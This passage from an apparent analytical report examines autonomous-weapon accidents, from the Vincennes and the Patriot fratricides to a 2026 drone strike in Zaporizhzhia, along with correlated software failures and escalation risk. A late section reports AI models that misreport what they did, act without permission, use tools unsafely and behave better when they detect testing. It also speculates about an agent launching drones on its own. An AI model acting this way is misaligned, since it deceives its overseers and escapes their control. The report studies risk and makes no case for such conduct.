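
The slow supervisor has a working stop button but presses it too late to save anyone. With these figures, supervision stops helping once the delay reaches about three minutes and ten seconds. If the drone fired once a second, supervision would stop helping once the delay reached 19 seconds.

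People can take much longer than that to understand a fault. Scharre's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed when it should have been open, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and a repair tag covered one of the indicator lights they needed. They eventually contained the accident, and no one died.

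The result for a human in the loop also holds only if the operator notices the first mistake. An operator who keeps approving wrong targets could use up all 20 missiles, though probably more slowly than the drone would alone.

A loitering munition can make only one attack, so M is 1 and the formula gives two deaths whatever the human's role in the loop. Taking the human out of the loop can still make a wrong attack more likely, partly because the weapon has more time to come across a wrong target. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours.

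The harm also grows if people launch many such weapons at once. A unit that launches 20 Harpies and then learns that the first has hit a friendly radar may be unable to recall the other 19, which run the same software. Scharre uses the term "aggregate damage potential" for the total harm that all weapons of one type in use at the same time could do. He gives a real example of a shared software fault, though not in an autonomous weapon. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line, and the pilots nearly lost the aircraft.

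Damage potential is the harm an accident would do in the worst case, so it puts an upper limit on d, the average harm per accident in the formula for expected harm, N × p × d. Most accidents will do less. For example, a missile aimed at the wrong place may hit an empty field. But Scharre notes that a weapon that ignores commands can cause trouble without attacking anyone, because it can keep people out of an area as a minefield would.

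### Accidents before machine learning

Some of the most informative accidents happened in air defence, where software has for decades helped people decide when to fire. None of the weapons in the three accidents below used modern machine learning, so these accidents provide no evidence about how learned perception fails. They show how people and automated weapons can fail together.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with two missiles. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed the data, but it could not tell an airliner from a fighter. The crew had to identify the aircraft, and the captain decided whether to fire.

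The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes two main errors. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A crew member checking identification signals picked up a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the airliner was one. The signal may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. The device used to check signals did not automatically follow a moving aircraft, so it could keep receiving signals from the airfield after the airliner had left.

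Another crew member then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings showed it climbing, and his own display would have shown the same. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but passed the report on as fact. Medical specialists suggested that the crew member had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that does not fit what they expect. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Tragedy Without Blame*, pointed out that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly.

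The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. He had known about it for around four minutes, and had less than one minute to decide once it came within about ten miles.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data, but he wanted better displays because the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. Crowe doubted that the altitude error had settled the decision, but General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

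The shootdown was mostly operator error, but the identification device and the displays probably helped mislead the crew. If so, it was also partly an accident in this report's sense. It shows that a mistake by people working with automation can do great harm. Having a human in the loop kept the number of wrong attacks to one, but could not reduce the deaths from that attack.

**The Patriot fratricides, 2003.** During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The Patriot's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed. The human operator accepted the software's classification and approved the launch, which killed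 both crew members. The Register (2004) quotes a British finding that the American troops were inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology".

The US Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready without realising, or without remembering, that it was in automatic mode and would therefore fire. The battery fired, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre reports that army investigators could not explain why the missile targeted that aircraft.

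Two of the Patriots' 11 attacks in the campaign, or 18%, were fratricides, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, so the batteries shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,500. The two rates differ so much because there were very few real targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. A drone searching for rare targets faces the same problem, because even if it seldom mistakes something else for a target, a large share of its attacks can be errors.

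The board also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. The same poor identification had already shown up in many training exercises. Doing more harm than this would have taken time, but the Patriots had many opportunities. The board estimated that the 60 batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

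In October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an army exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The gun had two barrels and could fire about 18 rounds a second, so the soldiers around it had almost no time to intervene. Early press reports blamed its computer, but South Africa's defence minister later blamed a mechanical failure. If the minister was right, the accident is weak evidence about autonomy, though much better evidence that a fast weapon can kill many people before anyone can reach the controls.

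### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The accidents of 1988, 2003 and 2007 involved older automation. The best-documented killing of civilians by a weapon that reportedly used modern machine learning to pick a target happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station, and a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48 died of their injuries. LB.ua's *Ворог атакує АЗС у Запоріжжі є 5 поранених оновлено* (2026), published the same day, reported five people wounded and strikes on petrol stations since the morning.

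Seven weeks later, The New York Times published an investigation of the strike. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's operators sent it to that station. Its software picked a target near the end of the flight, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and scattered fragments, and that investigators believe it was heading for the station's propane tanks.

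Meduza reports that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators found cameras, but no antennas for communicating with an operator, in the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones also contained Jetson Orin computers, from the same Nvidia range as the Lancet's. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

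Ukrainian officials also said the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. Experts could view its stored pictures of the ground, which the drone could use to stay on course. They could also view its code, from which they said they could tell which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The newspaper sent photographs of the recovered hardware to Nvidia, which confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin. Nvidia denied selling the computers in Russia but said that resellers offer them widely.

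There is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. A drone without an antenna cannot receive radio commands, and the lack of radio signals from the group also supports this. Investigators had also found similar wreckage before the July attack, so they did not have to infer the design from one badly damaged drone.

The evidence that software chose the target is weaker. A drone with a camera, a computer and pictures of the ground could fly to a fixed point by map matching without recognising a propane tank. The main evidence that the drone did more is the code, which outsiders know about only through Ukrainian experts. The published investigation did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the computers inside.

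The Ukrainian investigators have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but they had direct access to the evidence, and outside sources have confirmed part of their account. Their explanation also fits earlier reports. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported three days before the strike that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in the region. The investigators are probably right about how the drone worked, but confirming it would require independent experts to examine the code from the drone that killed the three people.

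Even if they are right, it is debatable whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only decided which part to hit, but if the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. Under the US directive, the petrol station resembles the tank formation that a person has picked out, so the drone may have been less autonomous in the legal sense than the headlines suggested.

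### Whether the deaths were an accident

The attack on the petrol station was almost certainly deliberate. People programmed the drone to go there, and LB.ua reported strikes on several stations that day. In June, drone attacks on petrol stations had already led the regional governor to plan mobile stations, as the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Из-за атак рф дронами в Запорожье планируют запустить мобильные АЗС* (2026).

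The crash into the wall, however, was presumably unintended. Read literally, the definition counts the deaths as an accident, because the drone behaved in a way its users did not intend and the explosion killed people. Oddly, if the drone had reached a propane tank and killed the same people, the deaths would not count as an accident, because the drone would have done what its users wanted.

A better test is to compare the harm with what would probably have happened if the weapon had worked. Suppose a drone hits a wall and kills three people. The failure is responsible for all three deaths if the drone would have killed nobody at its intended target, but it did not add to the expected number of deaths if the drone would have killed five there. Under this test, a missile that misses an army base and hits a school would also count as an accident, even though the attack on the base was deliberate.

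In Zaporizhzhia, an explosion at the propane tanks could easily have killed people as well, perhaps more of them. Nobody has published an estimate of the toll, which would have depended on where people were standing. The deaths therefore fit better under misuse, or under expected collateral damage if Russia regarded the station as a military target. The drone's navigation still failed, and engineers should count that failure when they assess how reliable such drones are.

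Autonomy could still have contributed to the harm despite this classification. The Kyiv Post, which published Zakharchenko's report, warned that the autonomous Molniyas may evade conventional drone detectors, so people on the ground may get less warning. Better software might have steered the drone around the building and made the attack more destructive. Reducing accidents would not necessarily have saved the three people, because the users intended to attack the station.

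### Test mishaps and targeting aids

Several American systems have failed in tests without killing anyone. In August 2025 Reuters reported two mishaps with the US Navy's drone boats. In one, a boat stalled during a test off California, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

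In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal described further problems with systems from Anduril, the maker of the Altius. During a navy exercise that May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software stopped responding properly and sat idle in the water. Sailors warned that such problems could lead to deaths. In August, a test of Anduril's Anvil, an interceptor that crashes into other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

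These mishaps did little harm. Many of the idle boats had stopped because their software treated stopping as the safe response to a fault. That may be sensible on a test range, but a boat that stops during a battle could block another vessel or be captured. The towed boat was more dangerous because it accelerated while a person was close to it. Neither failure involved choosing a wrong target, so these tests provide information about navigation and control but almost none about how often an autonomous weapon would attack the wrong target.

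Software can also contribute to a mistaken strike without controlling the weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people and that checks had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a person before approving an attack. Israel's army denied using AI to identify terrorists.

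If the officers' figures were right, about 3,700 people on the list could have been there by mistake. The officers described a general error rate, and their account does not establish how many deaths, or which ones, resulted from wrong entries. To attribute a particular strike to the program, an investigator would need its output, the information the officer saw and the reason for approving the attack. The Vincennes investigators had comparable evidence in the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony.

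According to the officers, people approved the attacks, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. But a targeting aid can still have a high damage potential, because it can repeat an error across thousands of people, and an officer who approves one wrong entry may not discover the mistake before approving the next.

### Why the known toll is low

The Patriot and South African accidents killed 12 people in total. The Vincennes killed many more, but mainly through human error. None of these deaths resulted from machine learning, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia probably do not count as an accident. The toll could be this low for five reasons, which have different implications for the future.

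For most of their history, few armies used autonomous weapons, and those weapons rarely had reason to attack. A Phalanx gun may spend years on a ship without firing at a real missile. The small number of attacks is a good explanation for the low toll from accidents up to about 2024. It is less convincing for the war in Ukraine if, in May 2025, Russia really was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that could choose their own targets. At that rate, even a 1% accident rate would mean about 9 to 15 accidents a month, although many might kill nobody.

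Most of the newer weapons are small drones, which carry far less explosive than a bomber. This limits the harm they do in an open field, but less so next to a fuel tank or in a crowd. The two missiles fired by the Vincennes did not have unusually large warheads, but they killed 290 people because they hit an airliner. The cheap computers that choose targets in small drones can also go into much more powerful weapons. The Insider reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found one, a Jetson Orin, in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, though this does not prove that the missile chooses its own targets.

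The low toll is plausibly due in large part to limits on where these weapons operate and how often they can attack, which leave them fewer chances to hit the wrong target. Loitering munitions can attack only once, and air-defence guns protect a small area. Many newer systems have operated on test ranges or near the front, where there are usually fewer civilians than in a city. The quadcopters near Bakhmut, for instance, reportedly searched a set area at the front. These limits offer less protection when an army sends waves of single-use drones into a city, as Russia did in Zaporizhzhia.

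People still choose the target in nearly all drone attacks in Ukraine. Human approval can prevent some mistaken attacks, and it makes it easier to stop after the first one. In both the Vincennes shootdown and the first Patriot fratricide, a person approved the mistaken attack, partly because they put too much trust in what the system or the crew reported. But neither the ship nor the battery went on to shoot down a series of friendly or civilian aircraft.

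Human approval also affects how many accidents are recorded. When a person approves an attack that software recommended, investigators may record an operator error even if the software made the first mistake. The number of accidents can then understate how many deaths software contributed to. If armies remove the human, some of these mistakes will start to count as accidents, so the recorded number could rise even if the weapons make no more mistakes than before.

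**Secrecy and missing evidence.** Armies have reasons to hide their failures, and attack drones often destroy the evidence. The United States published only a summary of the Defense Science Board's findings on the Patriot and classified the full report. Even without secrecy, an accident may be hard to recognise. Thousands of Ukrainian civilians have died in Russian air attacks, according to ZN.UA's *Дрон із системою штучного інтелекту самостійно обрав ціль* (2026). A building hit by mistake may look much like one that the drone's users chose as a target.

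A short calculation shows how much missing evidence matters. Suppose armies make 1,000 autonomous attacks and nobody hears of an accident. If every accident became known, the true rate would probably be below 0.3% per attack, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

But if only one accident in ten becomes known, the same lack of reports is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, or 30 accidents in 1,000 attacks. More attacks without a known accident would lower both estimates, but the second would still be ten times the first. Nobody knows what share of accidents becomes public, so outsiders cannot calculate the true rate from the number reported.

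An autonomous weapon that shot down an airliner would be impossible to conceal, so the public record is fairly good evidence that such disasters have been rare. But it is poor evidence about smaller accidents, such as drones hitting the wrong truck, killing a few soldiers from their own side or striking a house in occupied territory. Human approval and limits on missions probably explain the low toll more than reliable target recognition does, since combat has produced hardly any public data on how often the recognition is right.

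Investigators learned about Zaporizhzhia partly by luck. Some of the drones came down without exploding in a city that Ukraine controlled, and their computers were largely intact and unencrypted. If all the drones had exploded, or if Russia had encrypted the computers, the deaths would probably have been attributed to another ordinary drone attack.

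## Whether better and more numerous weapons mean more harm

Better software should make each attack by an autonomous weapon less likely to go wrong. Accidents could still do more harm in total if there are more attacks or if each accident does more harm. Expected harm is N × p × d, where N is the number of attacks, p is the chance that an attack ends in an accident, and d is the average harm per accident. The figures in this table are invented.

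| Situation | Attacks a year | Chance of an accident | Deaths per accident | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 2 | 20 |
| Safer weapons, but far more attacks and worse accidents | 20,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 200 |
| Much safer weapons and more attacks | 10,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, an attack is a tenth as likely to end in an accident as in the first row. But there are 20 times as many attacks and each accident kills five times as many people. Together these two increases multiply expected deaths by 100, so even with the lower accident rate, expected deaths rise tenfold. In the third row, there are ten times as many attacks as in the first row, but the accident rate is a hundredth as high, so expected deaths fall to a tenth.

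The number of attacks can grow that fast. Successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in Ukraine in about eight months of 2026, although people still chose nearly all of the targets. The harm per accident cannot grow as much while most of these weapons are small drones that can attack only once. It would grow if armies put the same software into cruise missiles or into aircraft that carry many missiles. Nobody has published figures showing how the accident rate in combat is changing.

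Scharre gives a reason to doubt that the accident rate will fall steadily as weapons become more capable. More capable weapons usually need more software, and the industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those rates, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's code, but it had only about 500,000 lines and teams of engineers to check them. These error rates don't include the mistakes of learned models, which can misclassify a van even if every line of code is correct.

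### When many weapons share a fault

Suppose one army has 1,000 weapons, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing during an operation. Another army's 1,000 weapons all run the same software, which has a 0.1% chance of a fault that makes every weapon fail during the operation. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but only the second army has a realistic chance of all its weapons failing at once.

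| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The second army risks a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a fault. Only this army has a real chance of losing control of all its weapons, but it will probably have the better record until that happens. If each army completes 100 operations without a failure, both will have seen 100,000 successful uses. That is good evidence that the first army's weapons rarely fail, but the second army has had only 100 chances to discover its shared fault.

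Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He thinks a software error, an unexpected situation, hacking or enemy deception could cause it. People make mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same mistake.

He illustrates this by imagining that nobody could have stopped the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The fault behind the F/A-18 shootdown was probably too rare to happen again. But the errors that killed the Tornado's crew could have recurred as more aircraft flew past. A day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, though nobody died.

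But human mistakes are not always independent. An army investigation criticised the Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", a habit they shared. Soldiers who have the same training and see the same misleading display may well make the same error. People still vary more than copies of a program do, but keeping them in the loop protects against correlated failure only if they check the software's answer for themselves.

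Backup systems can also fail together. In 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls. An earthquake cut the plant's main power supply, and the tsunami that followed sent waves of more than 40 feet over the walls, knocking out 12 of the generators. Having many generators did little good because the same flood could reach most of them. Similarly, a second target detector does little to make a weapon safer if smoke blinds both detectors.

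Driverless cars have already had a correlated failure. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected, and local police blamed a "system failure". Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The Next Web (2026) quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, as saying that driverless cars may be safer than people on average but can "still go wrong in completely new ways". Unlike the cars, which stopped, weapons that shared a targeting fault could fail by attacking.

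A shared fault does not always make every machine fail, because something also has to trigger it. In April 2026 an empty car belonging to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, lists the same defect in all 3,791 of the company's driverless vehicles but describes only one driving into a flood. The others had not met the conditions that would reveal the fault.

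### Software updates and swarms

Updates can remove a shared fault as quickly as they can spread one, whereas a lesson learned by one human driver does not reach thousands of others the same day. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted all the affected cars, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

Armies would find it harder to detect and correct faults. A drone without an antenna cannot receive a correction after launch, and a unit at the front may be using drones that left the factory months earlier. The army also has to notice the fault, which is difficult when the weapon destroys its own camera.

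New software can also bring new faults. If an army updates its weapons every month and each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious shared fault, the chance of at least one over ten years is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%

Trying each update on a few weapons first would reduce the danger. It would also delay improvements that soldiers need because the enemy has changed its camouflage or tactics.

An army could instead divide its 1,000 weapons among ten different programs. If each program has an independent 0.1% chance of a fault that disables its 100 weapons, the average number of failures is still one. The chance of some failure rises to about 1%, but a single fault can disable only 100 weapons, and losing all 1,000 becomes practically impossible. This works only if the programs are different, and ten detectors adapted from the same public model could share its weaknesses. Maintaining ten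 programs also costs more than maintaining one.

Weapons in a swarm are more likely to fail together because they are in the same place at the same time, so they meet the same conditions. Suppose a fault appears only in conditions found in 1% of places. If an army sends 1,000 drones to 1,000 unrelated places, about ten will fail. If it sends them all to one place, there is a 1% chance that all of them will fail. The average number of failures is the same, but the swarm risks a single, much larger accident.

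Requiring several drones to identify the same target before any of them attacks filters out independent mistakes. But drones that run the same software and view a bus from similar angles may all misidentify it in the same way.

### Reasons to expect better machines to save lives

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties in war, and that calls for a ban were therefore premature. One good reason to think robots could reduce casualties is that they do not have to protect their own lives. A robot can wait to identify a stranger in situations where a soldier who waited might be shot, because an army can replace the robot.

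A machine's threshold for attacking depends on b, the benefit of attacking a real enemy, and c, the harm of attacking someone else. Attacking is worthwhile on average when q, the chance that a person or vehicle is really an enemy, exceeds c / (b + c).

Suppose c is 10. For a soldier whose life is in danger, b might also be 10, because the benefit of attacking a real enemy includes surviving. That soldier would attack when at least 50% sure that the target is an enemy. If only a cheap robot is in danger, b might be 1, and the robot should attack only if that probability is at least 91%.

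Machines also do not panic or take revenge. A crew member on the Vincennes, under stress, reported that the Iranian airliner was descending when it was climbing. Software that used the ship's own altitude data would not have made that error. Scharre notes that people sometimes commit atrocities deliberately. Although he worries about mass fratricide, he credits precision-guided weapons with greatly reducing civilian casualties.

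These are strong arguments that robots could be more careful than soldiers, but whether they will be depends on what armies ask for. An army that badly wants to destroy a target can set b high for a robot too. The robot must also estimate q correctly, and learned models are often overconfident about unfamiliar objects. A robot without anger may still carry out an atrocity if its commander orders one.

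Lewis (2018) made a different case for optimism in a report for CNA, an American research organisation. He compared common fears about military AI with how armed forces use weapons. He found that many of the fears depended on technology that did not exist or left out the larger process around an attack, in which a weapon is only one part. He concluded that these particular dangers posed a low risk of civilian casualties and fratricide in practice.

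Critics who consider only the detector's error rate can overestimate the harm, because people may have studied the area, checked where friendly troops are and set limits on the mission before a drone takes off.

But Lewis also identified operational risks that the popular fears overlooked, and warned that armies might concentrate on building a capability and neglect what they need to use it safely. He reached his conclusion in 2018, before drones were choosing targets in Ukraine. In the Bakhmut test, people reportedly chose the area but had no way to stop the quadcopters once they started searching. The process still reduced the risk before the search began, but it could not correct a mistake afterward.

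### What driverless cars can tell us

Driverless cars provide the best large-scale evidence that machine-learning systems can be safer than people. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The 95% reduction means about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

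The comparison is fairly careful. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and uses crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. Its methods have been peer reviewed. People fail to report many minor crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious injuries, and the omission, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

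The result applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The human figures exclude freeways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison between human drivers and driverless cars exists. Roughly three serious crashes are also too few to show how often a much rarer disaster might happen.

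The differences between driving and war are larger. An enemy will try to fool a weapon. A self-driving car can usually slow down when its software is uncertain, and it never has to choose what to hit, whereas a weapon has to attack some objects and spare others that may look almost the same. There is also no accident rate for human-controlled weapons in similar battles, comparable to crashes per mile for cars, so nobody can say whether an autonomous weapon is 95% safer or five times more dangerous.

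Waymo's cars show that learned systems can be at least as reliable as people in complicated public places. If weapons improved on soldiers by as much as these cars improve on human drivers, armies could make almost 20 times as many attacks without causing more serious accidents. But Waymo achieved its record with detailed maps, constant monitoring and gradual expansion. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) lists trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads among the company's usual steps for entering a new place. An army at war may not have time for such preparation.

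### Whether safer weapons would see more use

People may respond to a safer machine by taking more risks with it. Suppose a commander will accept ten accidental deaths a year. If each attack causes an average of 0.01 accidental deaths, the commander can order 1,000 attacks. If better software reduces that average to 0.001, the commander can order 10,000, and the expected number of deaths is still ten. Real commanders do not work to such an exact limit, and they can run out of targets or money. But some increase in attacks is likely, because a weapon that seldom hits the wrong thing is more useful.

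Waymo's move onto freeways shows how a good record in one place can encourage use in another. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May after cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into the same construction closure near San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

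California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The regulator said the problem had recurred despite corrective actions after similar incidents in May. Nobody was hurt in the closure, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in every city. A few incidents cannot establish whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. But their record on city streets did not guarantee that they could handle roadworks on a freeway. Three cars entering the same closure also looks like a small correlated failure.

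Something similar happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because some cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. The company believed the cars now handled such situations better than people. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said updates had fixed the problem.

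Scharre points out that commanders can send autonomous weapons, which have no crew, to places where they would not risk a pilot. This protects soldiers, but it may also lead to attacks that would not otherwise happen, perhaps in places where nobody knows much about the civilians nearby. Precision may have the same effect, since a commander who would not shell a town might send a precise drone into it.

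Much therefore depends on whether the new attacks replace more harmful ones. No army publishes the real figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an artillery strike on a truck kills 0.1 civilians on average and a drone strike kills 0.02. Replacing 1,000 artillery strikes with 1,000 drone strikes would reduce expected civilian deaths from 100 to 20. If drones are so convenient that the army makes 6,000 strikes, expected deaths rise to 120. The total stays below 100 only if the army makes fewer than 5,000 drone strikes. So Arkin could be right about each attack while the total number of civilian deaths still rises.

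### Weapons directed by general-purpose agents

Most current weapons use narrow models that recognise objects or steer towards them. A general-purpose AI agent can plan and carry out many kinds of task, using other software to do so. If armies let such agents direct weapons, they would hand over broader decisions, such as where to search or which drones to send. Overton (2026) warns in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* that armies are making more use of AI in targeting as the systems become harder to understand.

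A more capable agent can be less well behaved. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had been due for release in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

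Newer models do not always behave worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra is very good at noticing when someone is testing it, so it may behave better in tests than in use. OpenAI also found it much harder to monitor than earlier models.

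None of these tests involved weapons, so any conclusions about weapons are inferences. An agent that uses a software tool without permission might also launch a drone without permission, or take over another unit's drones to finish its mission. If it then gave a false account, investigators might not learn that there had been an accident. These outcomes are plausible because the agent would be making the same kinds of decisions about what its task allows and what to report. But the rates from the tests are of almost no use for estimating how often this would happen in a military system with different instructions, tools and training.

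The inference does not apply to narrow target detectors, because they don't pursue tasks or write reports that they could falsify. No army has confirmed letting a general-purpose agent choose and attack targets by itself. The closest known case is the Russian freelancers' design for a swarm.

If armies adopted such agents, all three parts of expected harm could change. One agent could direct many weapons, which would raise both the number of attacks and the harm from a single bad decision. But a capable agent might detect a school or a surrendering soldier that a simple detector would miss, which would lower the accident rate. Copies of the same agent could also share a fault across otherwise unrelated weapons, such as drones, boats and artillery.

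OpenAI's decision is also somewhat reassuring, because the company found the problems in testing and gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks. An army could likewise give up a weapon that failed its tests, though the delay would be riskier if it had a rival.

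## How an accident could lead to war or a global catastrophe

An autonomous weapon that kills a few people by mistake could lead to many more deaths if the attack started a war. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows through acts that no side intended to escalate it. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, use narrower categories. They call escalation "inadvertent" when someone acts on wrong information, and "accidental" when people and machines fail together without anyone making a properly informed decision. A misfiring weapon could lead to either, and the broader definition covers both.

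### From a misfire to a war

Suppose an armed patrol drone mistakes a rival country's supply truck for a missile launcher and kills the soldiers in it. In the usual account of how this leads to war, the rival government thinks the attack was deliberate and responds with force, and the fighting then grows before leaders can stop it. The chance of this happening in a given year is roughly

m × a × b × c

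where m is the chance of such a misfire, a is the chance that the rival thinks it was deliberate, b is the chance that the rival then responds with force, and c is the chance that the fighting grows into a war. With invented values of 10%, 30%, 50% and 20%, the result is 0.3% a year. Raising each of the last three by half would more than triple it, to about 1%, so autonomy could matter a great deal even if it had only a modest effect at each step. The formula leaves out governments that retaliate for an attack they know was a mistake, perhaps because the public is angry.

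A misfire could start a war only where rival forces are close together but not yet at war. A drone that hits the wrong truck in Ukraine cannot start a war there, although one that strayed into a neighbouring country might widen the existing war. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists several places where rival forces regularly meet, including the India–Pakistan border, the South China Sea and the Black Sea. Drones have already been involved in tense incidents in the East China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

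The rival government may then not know whether a national leader or a local commander ordered the attack, or whether the software malfunctioned. CNAS points out that human soldiers create the same uncertainty. But soldiers can use their judgement to follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas a machine can only follow its programming. Autonomy could make an apology for an accidental attack more believable, because people know that software fails. But a government that attacked on purpose could also blame the software, and rivals who expected this would be less likely to believe an honest apology.

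In the last step, machines on both sides might answer each other's attacks faster than leaders can confer. This could happen only if both armies had let their machines return fire without approval and the machines were within range of each other. Leaders may also be unable to call the machines back. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because news travelled slowly. A swarm without a radio link could likewise keep attacking after a ceasefire.

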